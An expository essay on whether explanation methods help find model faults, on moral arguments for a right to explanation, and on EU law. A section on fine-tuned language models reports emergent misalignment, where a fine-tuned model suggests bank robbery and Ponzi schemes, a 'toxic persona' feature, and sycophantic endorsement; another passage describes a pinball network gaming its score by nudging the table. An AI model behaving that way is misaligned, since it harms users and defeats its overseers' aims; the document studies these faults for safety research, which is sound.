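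The experiments by D'Amour and colleagues support step 1. Step 2 is true of a single test but not of a well-chosen series. If the engineer changes only the postcode on a thousand applications and the scores fall, she has found a cause using only inputs and outputs. This behavioural test is also a kind of occlusion, so there is no sharp line between testing a model and explaining it. Step 3 has exceptions too, because retraining the model on broader data sometimes removes the errors even though she never learns what caused them. The argument gives her a good reason to look for the cause, but it doesn't show that she needs heatmaps, Shapley values or sparse autoencoders to find it.

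The case of Clever Hans, a Berlin horse, is a famous precedent that involved no interpretability tools. In the early 1900s, Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof, and a commission of experts seemed to confirm it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions to which they did not know the answers. Hans failed, because he had been responding to cues in the questioner's posture. Machine-learning researchers now use the horse's name for models that get the right answers from a spurious correlation.

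Researchers used an equally simple test to find a similar fault in language models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, recall that the popular datasets allowed models to predict the label from only one of the two sentences. Other teams then filtered the data or changed the training to remove this shortcut. A later study found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use the shortcut, so the simple test had shown that it existed in the data but not that a given model relied on it.

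Behavioural tests also require someone to think of the right test. The bank's engineer can vary ten fields one by one, but there is no complete list of the ways a photograph or a paragraph could change. The best argument for explanation methods is therefore that they can point to causes nobody had suspected. The evidence for this is mostly case reports.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

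In the mid-1990s a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.) *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project nevertheless rejected the network.

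A less accurate model in the same project consisted of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients' death rate low.

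Testing on more records would not have revealed this, because the held-out patients had received the same care, so a model that treats asthma as protective predicts their deaths better than one that doesn't. Caruana and colleagues add that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data. The case supports the argument better than most because neither a larger test set nor better data was a realistic alternative.

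However, nobody explained the neural network. The team saw the pattern in the readable rules and inferred that the network must have learned it too. They could have checked by switching the asthma entry on and off and watching the network's output. Comparing deaths among patients with and without asthma would also have shown the pattern in the data. One of the project's datasets had only 46 features, so a team willing to take the time could have gone through them all. Doctors would still have had to decide which patterns were dangerous, and the readable rule showed them one to examine.

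The team knew several ways to correct the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients. They gave up the network because they didn't know what else was wrong with it. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They used logistic regression instead, in which they could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

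Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where y is 1 for a patient who died and g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions add up. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease, and says that the rules of the 1990s had shown neither the chest-pain pattern nor the heart-disease one. The project's worry about other hidden faults was probably justified.

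Doctors can repair this model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Caruana warns against removing asthma from the data instead, presumably because related features such as wheezing would then carry the same pattern. The repaired model should do slightly worse on the old records, so the usual accuracy test can't confirm that the repair was right. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana says an insurer forecasting costs should keep the asthma term, because it makes the forecast more accurate.

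### Snow, author names and source tags

To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, the number who suggested that the classifier might be using the snow or the background rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3.

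Nearly half the students had thought of the snow after seeing ten pictures without explanations. Since no group looked at the pictures a second time without LIME, some of the improvement may have come from the second look. A student who suspected the snow could also have tested the idea with a few more pictures of huskies in snow. The experiment does suggest that LIME helped students move from a guess to something closer to a diagnosis, but the researchers had planted the fault and nobody needed to repair it.

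The same paper describes how a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" was repaired. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects, because it relied on details such as author names and message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers with no expertise in machine learning to read LIME explanations for ten posts and mark words the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, then repeated the process twice with new workers. The three rounds took just under eleven minutes of work for each final classifier, and accuracy on the web pages improved considerably.

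The web pages had already exposed the failure, and the explanations supplied a list of words to remove. Accuracy on the posts would have been a poor guide, because a version the researchers cleaned by hand did worse on the posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). No workers tried the same job without LIME, for example by crossing out words on a list of those most typical of each group, so the experiment shows that explanations can lead to an easy repair, but not that the repair required them.

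In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a fault that nobody had planted. They compared two classifiers that were both very accurate on horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to draw heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the output. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for a deep neural network, but for an older type of classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the source of the photograph.

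The team then tested this diagnosis. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" output but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL challenge had overlooked the tags for years.

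The heatmap revealed the tags and linked them to a particular model, which makes this probably the clearest case of an explanation pointing to an unsuspected cause. Someone looking through all the horse pictures might have noticed the tags, but would not have learned that one classifier depended on them while the neural network did not. Lapuschkin and colleagues used their edits to confirm the diagnosis rather than to build a better classifier, although cropping out the tags and retraining would be an obvious repair.

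The neural network also had a fault. It accepted only square images, so the team had to pad the others at the borders. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only when a program grouped similar heatmaps and the aeroplane pictures fell into distinct clusters. They then changed the padding, which strongly affected the output.

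Explanation was less necessary in their third example, because anyone who watched a game could have seen what the network was doing. The network played computer pinball and had excellent scores, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. It was nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch.

### Hospitals and scanners in chest X-rays

Testing X-ray models at other hospitals was the main way researchers discovered that the models were relying on the wrong things. For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from these two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from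 Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2%) than in the NIH data (1.2%), so a network could do well just by recognising the hospital. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team assembled groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in those rates. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The team had shown, without explaining any individual predictions, that the imbalance raised the network's AUC at the original hospitals and lowered it in Indiana.

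Heatmaps played a smaller part. The team trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to mark left and right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The heatmaps also applied only to this network, which may have used different cues from the one that predicted pneumonia. The team missed another clue, that one department's scanner stored its X-rays in inverted colours, until they looked through the images themselves.

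*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports a similar repair. The researchers trained a pneumonia model not to depend on the view position, which is whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The model made better predictions than a standard model on data from another hospital. The researchers had to choose which property to exclude, but a radiologist could have suggested view position without a heatmap.

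*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) makes a stronger case for explanations. Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on data from other hospitals. Heatmaps highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image as well as the lungs, which suggested that the networks had relied on differences between the sources.

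The team also trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The network changed the lungs in ways that radiologists would expect, but it also added and removed markers. To confirm that the detectors used these markers, the team swapped them between positive and negative images. This changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

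The external test had exposed the failure, and the explanations had helped to identify its causes. But DeGrave and colleagues also found that external tests can miss shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the view position in both datasets, and some differences in patient positioning also carried over. A detector that relied on a difference common to both datasets would pass the external test for the wrong reason, so even the half of the performance that survived the test was partly suspect. This is a good argument against the claim that engineers only need to test more widely.

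To fix such faults, DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting better data and predicting something more clinically useful, such as how severe the signs of COVID-19 are. Better data may be hard to get, since detectors trained on their second dataset also did poorly elsewhere, even though its positive and negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also notes that adding more data does not necessarily help, and proposes checking the images before training.

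Such checks can find shortcuts even when there is no diagnostic model to explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each look for one kind of shortcut. If such a model can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. An engineer could run this check before training a diagnostic model, but only for the shortcuts she has thought of.

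### Fine-tuned language models

In the language-model cases of 2025, researchers mostly knew about the fault before they began to explain it. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, in this case insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model suggested ways to make money quickly that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

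To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 test prompts and selected the 1,000 features of most interest among those whose average activation had risen. They then steered the model with these features, adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers in the original model. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature.

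The team also found that, after the training on insecure code, 200 harmless training examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. But this repair was ordinary retraining and did not use the toxic persona feature. Harmless examples worked even when they had nothing to do with alignment. The feature may be more useful as an early warning, because it sometimes indicated misalignment before the test questions did. An engineer could then stop and retrain sooner, provided the next fault involves the same feature.

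Researchers could also check some of the models more simply, by reading their chain of thought, the intermediate text that reasoning models write before they answer. In some misaligned models, this text mentioned a "bad boy" persona. OpenAI says that this check is useful with current reasoning models but may not remain so, and that it isn't possible with models that don't produce a chain of thought.

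Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe two weaknesses of the earlier method. It requires a healthy version of the model for comparison, and the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Their new method compares good and bad answers by one model to the same prompt. For each feature it estimates how much less likely an answer would become if the feature went back to its average level:

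δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the slope of the loss. The loss is lower when the answer is more likely. If the slope along d is −2 and the activation is 0.5 above average in that direction, δ is 1, so resetting the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 1. This estimate is linear and can be poor if the slope changes along the way. The researchers subtract δ for the good answer from δ for the bad one, average over prompts, and use steering to test the top 100 features.

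They applied this to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and to a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the top 100 features could steer the behaviour than with the earlier method. The same feature came first in both, which surprised the researchers. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. They named it "provocative" because it made the model's answers aggressive and incendiary.

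This is one of the few case reports that compare two methods on the same fault. But both methods came from OpenAI and need a sparse autoencoder, so the comparison doesn't show whether either is better than reading the bad answers or searching the training data. The researchers steered the models but did not report retraining one. In the first case they also knew the source of the fault, because the model was trained on inaccurate health information. The feature shared by the two cases is a more interesting discovery, because the behaviours looked unrelated from outside.

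### Claims that a test could disprove

Lee and colleagues argue that an explanation is a reliable basis for debugging only if it is falsifiable, meaning a targeted test could prove it wrong. The claim "The classifier pays attention to the background" would fit almost any result, whereas "The classifier will stop labelling the picture a horse if we remove the tag, and will label the car a horse if we add it" could fail in two ways. Engineers need claims like the second because a repair is also an intervention, and it will work only if they have correctly predicted its effect.

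They ask for a component with a stable role, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success. Internal features often fall short in one of three ways:

- Changing a feature may affect several behaviours at once.
- The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one.
- Several features may influence one behaviour, with no principled way to tell which of them is the cause.

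OpenAI's results illustrate the first and last of these problems. The provocative feature affects two different behaviours, and misalignment responds to many features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* even found that features that had become less active after fine-tuning affect misalignment. The steering experiments could have failed, so the claim that these features influence misalignment is falsifiable and has survived a test. The claim that one of them caused the fine-tuned model's misalignment is harder to test, because a feature may be able to produce a behaviour without having produced it in this case.

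The way researchers select features can make matters worse. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks features by how much their activity changed, then chooses among them by hand using their written labels. It gives priority to labels about toxic content, deception and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A feature with a harmless-sounding label is less likely to be chosen, however much it contributes to the fault, so the result could easily confirm what the researchers already expected.

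Lee and colleagues use a translation system to show how a claim can pass every available test and still mislead. In their example, all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the Spanish translation masculine. It may represent "doctor", in which case the system is biased, or "man", in which case the system may not be biased. Every sentence in the data fits both readings. A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish them, so the engineer has to test her explanation on inputs unlike those that suggested it. As a real example from language models, Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests, which researchers had identified in chat data but which did not carry over to web text.

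They do report some successes. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts chosen by experts and then computes its answer from them. In one study of knee X-rays, predictions improved significantly after experts corrected the concepts. Lee and colleagues rate concept bottleneck models as falsifiable, sparse autoencoders and probes as "maybe", and attention as not falsifiable. These ratings are their judgement, not an experimental result. They also regard falsifiability as necessary but not sufficient. The claim that the pneumonia network had learned the asthma pattern was falsifiable, but the team inferred it without testing it.

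### Unreported failures and missing comparisons

Engineers who inspect heatmaps and find nothing have little reason to publish, so we know some of the successes but not the number of attempts. This means we can't calculate how often explanation methods find faults. The aeroplane padding became a published example because a second method, grouping the heatmaps, happened to catch what inspecting them had missed. Without the grouping, the inspection would have seemed to show no fault.

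Even for the successes, we rarely know what the explanation contributed. To find out, we would have to give a second engineer the same model, the same amount of time and every tool except the explanation method. None of these case reports makes that comparison, though later researchers have planted known bugs in models and compared investigators with and without particular tools. Without it, it is easy to credit an explanation with finding a fault that ordinary testing would soon have found. It is also easy to give the explanation too little credit. Covering the lower left corners of the horse pictures seems an obvious test now that we know about them, but people used the pictures for years without thinking of it.

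## Moral arguments for and against a duty to explain

The engineer values an explanation if it helps her find or repair a fault. The refused applicant, by contrast, thinks the bank owes him an explanation whether or not the bank gains anything by giving one. Philosophers have defended this claim on several grounds, each of which calls for a different explanation.

Suppose the bank's model computes

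score = 100 − (debt as a percentage of income) − 5 × (late payments) − 10 (if the applicant lives in district D)

and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. The applicant earns $50,000 and lives in D. The bank's records show two late payments and $19,000 of debt, which is 38% of his income, so his score is 100 − 38 − 10 − 10 = 42. But he has since paid off a $5,000 car loan. His debt is really 28% of his income, and his score should have been 52. He knows nothing about the formula or the outdated record, only that the bank turned him down.

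### Explaining a decision and justifying it

The formula and the recorded inputs are a perfectly faithful explanation of the refusal, but they don't show that it was right. The debt figure is wrong, and the bank may have no good reason to deduct ten points for living in D. The bank could instead truthfully tell the applicant that lending to people who can't repay harms them. That might justify refusing some applicants, but it doesn't describe how the bank came to refuse this one.

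Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, distinguishes an explanation, which shows how and why an act came about, from a mere justification, which shows why the act was permissible. A justifying explanation does both. Drawing partly on work by Selbst and Barocas, he also separates three sources of opacity: a system may be secret, it may have too many parts for anyone to follow, or its mathematics may be beyond human understanding. The formula above is opaque only because it is secret, so the bank could remove the opacity by publishing it.

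Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" more broadly, for the question of whether anyone should use the model at all. This includes whether the model is reliable and whether it is fair and legitimate. They leave these questions to experts, who test the model and report to the public. An applicant can't be expected to do this testing, and he could not learn from a good report on the model whether refusing him was a mistake.

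### Informed self-advocacy

The best-known argument for a right to explanation comes from Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what he is accused of, and with teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of a proprietary scoring model that nobody could explain to them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

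1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" when they are subject to powerful institutions they can't avoid. This means having a say in the rules, adapting their behaviour to the rules, and getting mistakes corrected.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. The cost of providing them is one that nobody could reasonably reject.
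5. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

One objection to Premise 3 is that evidence of wrongdoing may be enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint without ever receiving an explanation of the rejections. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have recognised the test result as grounds for complaint. People need to know why an employer considers a reason relevant before they can see that it is a bad one.

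Premise 4 is harder to defend. A detailed explanation may be too complicated for most people to use, and a simple one may leave out what they need. To tailor explanations to each person, the bank would have to collect a lot of information about its applicants. Vredenburgh responds by proposing to require only a high-level description of the rules, along with free experts who help people use it, as caseworkers do in welfare offices.

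Her example of a useful high-level description comes from Australia, where an automated system sent people demands to repay welfare benefits. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, so someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they were entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct mistaken demands without an explanation of how the system had produced each one.

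On this argument, the bank owes the applicant its rules and its reasons for them, for example that people with past late payments default more often. It also owes him some general facts about what helps people repay, so that he can plan. These are facts about borrowers, not about the model. He could then ask why D loses him ten points, and the bank would have to answer. But he would find the outdated debt figure only if he or his adviser also asked to see his record.

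### The duty of those who govern

Lazar thinks that explanations are owed mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person affected. To govern, in his sense, is to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. He argues:

1. Those who govern others in matters of high stakes must follow proper procedures and have the authority to govern.
2. They don't meet this requirement unless the community can find out whether they meet it.
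3. The community can find out only if those who govern can explain their decisions.
4. They must therefore be able to explain their decisions to any reasonably competent citizen.

Lazar supports premise 2 by imagining a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you cannot establish that the constable has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to confer it. The example is persuasive about authority, which depends on other people recognising it. It is less clear that a fair procedure stops being fair when nobody can check it, although the public would have little reason to trust the procedure.

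If Lazar is right, the bank need not explain every refusal, but it must be able to explain its system when asked. It should be able to show what rules it applies, what data it trained the model on, and whether the model relies on factors relevant to the decision. It should also disclose whether a small change in the input, or an equally accurate model, would have produced a different answer. This disclosure would help the 200 applicants about whom two equally accurate models disagreed. But Lazar says the community does not need a technical account of how an inscrutable model works inside, so his argument offers little support for building circuit diagrams.

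It is debatable whether a bank governs anyone. Lazar counts credit decisions as exercises of power, but his main examples of governing are state agencies and the platforms that police online speech. He accepts that his conclusion depends on the system being used to govern. A scoring model that every lender uses seems more likely to meet that condition than one used by a single bank among many, since a rejected applicant can borrow elsewhere only if other lenders decide differently.

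One objection to a duty to explain is that some systems stop working well if people know how to game them. Lazar replies that the community's elected representatives can receive the explanation in confidence, as they might for military uses of AI. This protects the system but gives the applicant nothing he can use himself.

### Responsibility for a rule that nobody chose

The ten-point deduction for living in D came from a pattern the training procedure found, not from an employee's decision, so everyone involved can say that the rule wasn't their choice. Lazar considers this a particular danger of machine learning, which people use because it finds patterns they did not anticipate.

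His solution is to explain the human decisions that led to the output. If somebody must answer for a wrongful refusal, and people shaped the rule without writing it, an explanation has to show what each person contributed. Someone included addresses in the training data, someone set the pass mark at 50, someone decided how often to update the debt records, and someone chose what the model should predict. Huang and Grote mention a well-known medical case in which developers used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need for care, a choice with serious consequences.

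Shapley values for the applicant's score could show that his address mattered, but not who allowed the model to use it. The argument requires a record of decisions and approvals, which the bank has to keep while it builds the model because nobody can compute it afterwards. This record identifies who did what, but deciding who is to blame also requires judging, for example, whether the person who included the addresses could have foreseen the result.

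### Changing the next decision or overturning the last

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations would help people both to challenge decisions and to get better ones in future. Their argument is attractive because it asks so little of the lender. People need to know what made the difference to a decision, a counterfactual tells them, and the lender can produce one without opening the black box. For the refused applicant, at least three are true:

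- With $4,000 less debt, he would have scored 50 and got the loan.
- With no late payments, he would have scored 52 and got the loan.
- With an address outside D, he would have scored 52 and got the loan.

Huang and Grote argue that no single counterfactual is likely to serve both recourse and contestation. Someone who wants recourse, meaning a way to get a better decision next time, needs to know about things he can change, such as his debt. Someone who wants to contest the decision often needs to know about factors that should not have counted, many of which he can't change, such as race or age. Recourse also assumes that the decision was sound and that both sides want to cooperate, whereas contestation assumes that something went wrong, which the bank may prefer to hide. A bank that may choose among true counterfactuals can mention the debt and omit D. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation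 hacking" for this.

The wording also matters. If the bank tells the applicant that he needed $4,000 less debt, he may start saving, although he already owes $5,000 less than the bank thinks. If it tells him that his debt had to be at most 30% of his income, he can work out that it is 28% and that the record must be wrong. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, a mortgage refused because of a mistaken debt-to-income ratio, and conclude that lenders should simply show people their records and ask whether they are correct. That would catch the error every time, while a counterfactual catches it only if it concerns the wrong entry.

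In 2020, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan drew attention to the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations. The advice to cut debt by $4,000, for example, overlooks two problems mentioned earlier: features change together, and the easiest change differs from person to person. It also assumes that the bank will still be using the same formula when the applicant has finished repaying.

Some grounds for challenging a prediction take expert knowledge to recognise. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan patient whom a model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would not have given him this rating if he ate meat. The rating makes sense for most vegans, who tend to get less iron, but this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that in his case means too much iron. The counterfactual gives him good grounds to dispute the prediction, provided he knows how both his diet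 and his disorder affect his iron levels.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker. The applicant could ask what would happen if he lived outside D, then enter his real debt, and each answer would give him a ground for a challenge. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Huang and Grote admit that counterfactuals would therefore take far more resources to provide than their supporters had hoped.

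Even a good explanation may not get a decision changed. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that research on accountability has confused knowing why a decision was made with being able to challenge whether it was correct, and it proposes rights to evidence instead. It also reports six cases against online platforms that failed on legal doctrine despite full scrutiny of the algorithms.

### Detecting unfair treatment

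Institutions should treat people alike when they differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the decision. An applicant who is refused a loan cannot tell from that decision alone whether the bank has done so. If the bank changes only an irrelevant feature of the application and gets a different answer, the applicant has evidence that it has not. This is the case for using explanations to detect discrimination. Lazar accepts a version of it, as do Huang and Grote.

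The test is less useful when the unfairness works through another feature. The bank's formula does not include race, so changing the applicant's race would not change the result. Yet if most residents of D belong to one ethnic minority, the ten-point deduction falls mainly on that minority. Lazar adds that it may not make sense to change someone's race while holding everything else constant, because race affects so much else in their life. To find this kind of unfairness, someone has to compare how the bank treats many applicants. Vredenburgh suggests that free advocates could pool complaints, and that the institution should have to justify its procedure if a suspicious pattern appears.

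Testing features one at a time can also miss discrimination that depends on a combination of features. In an example from Huang and Grote, a rejected job applicant would not have got an interview if only their race were changed to white or only their gender to male, but would have got one if both were changed. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

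Statistics can't replace the individual test either, because a model may perform equally well for every group and still discriminate against one person, as Huang and Grote point out. But one person's case doesn't prove that the model is unfair to a whole group. Anyone who wants to use explanations to detect unfair treatment therefore also needs to compare groups, which doesn't require explaining the model.

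### Whether other means would do

That last point supports the sceptics, because if the real aims are reliability, fairness and the correction of errors, perhaps we should pursue them directly. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although they accept that explanations are sometimes important.

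Huang and Grote reply that these alternatives also have a drawback, because they leave the individual with no part in correcting decisions about himself. The loan example partly supports both sides. An audit of outcomes might reveal how the model treats people in D, but it could rate the bank highly overall and still miss one outdated car loan. Yet the best remedy for the car loan is to show the applicant his record, which is not an explanation of the model. Neither the audit nor the record gives him the bank's reason for using the rule, and Vredenburgh's argument seems strongest on this point.

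Alex John London raises a related objection from medicine, arguing that tested accuracy can matter more than explanation. In Lazar's version, a patient would sensibly prefer a mysterious treatment to an understandable one that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages often missing elsewhere: researchers can test treatments in controlled trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. A bank's interests differ from an applicant's, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't measure how often it refuses people wrongly.

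London's point also depends on testing a model for its intended use. The pneumonia network that treated asthma as protective was the most accurate on past records, but nobody had tested what would happen if hospitals used it to send patients home. Grote takes a middle position in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it makes them less likely to work on new patients or leads clinicians to use them badly. On that view, a doctor with good trial results may not need an explanation.

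Zerilli and colleagues ask whether critics hold machines to a higher standard than people, whose accounts of their own decisions are often rationalisations. Lazar answers that an institution can explain its decisions without knowing what anyone was thinking. A loan officer can state what rules she followed, what evidence she used and who authorised her, and a bank can state the same about its model. Vredenburgh's argument avoids the double standard because it applies to any opaque bureaucracy. She adds that the demands on algorithms should be at least as strict, since software can produce explanations easily. But she also holds that false explanations are useless or harmful, so easily produced explanations help her argument only if they are true, and how to establish that is still disputed.

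### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

Rudin thinks this dispute is a reason to avoid black boxes where the stakes are high. An inherently interpretable model avoids the risk that a post-hoc explanation is wrong about the case in question. If such a model can also be accurate enough, a lender has no good reason to use a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must always conflict, although many people believe it.

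Vredenburgh is more willing to let the bank keep a complex model and describe it with simpler rules, even somewhat inaccurate ones. She worries that banning complex models would give up too much, because accurate predictions can help distribute benefits fairly. Still, the two agree on some of the most serious cases. When a high-stakes system distributes harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

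Much of their disagreement is about a factual question, how often a readable model is accurate enough. The pneumonia data support Rudin, since the newer readable model did slightly better than a random forest. But accuracy and interpretability could still conflict in a particular task, even if they don't have to. Nobody has written a readable rule that can do what a large language model does, so anyone who accepts Rudin's argument has a reason to keep large language models out of high-stakes decisions altogether.

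The bank's formula already meets Rudin's standard. If the bank publishes it and shows the applicant his record, he can calculate the 42 himself, find the old car loan and see how many points he lost for his address. He can also be sure that these are the real reasons, which no post-hoc method could guarantee. The bank would still have to justify the ten points, and someone there would have to take responsibility for them.

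## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

Where the applicant lives and what kind of decision the bank made determine whether it must show him its formula, his record or anything else. Several rules in force in December 2026 require an explanation to be true, but none of them includes a test of whether it is true.

### The right to an explanation in European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h)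 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Legal scholars disputed for years whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which has no binding force of its own. The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

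The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. It disclosed a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but claimed that anything more was a trade secret. The Vienna court enforcing her right saw clear signs that this information was false, because the information suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the company had rated her as not creditworthy.

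The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to disclose to her. The expert said it had to give her her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

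The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can tell which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, and the company must give an explanation even if its system is complex. The Court added that it may be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have altered the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

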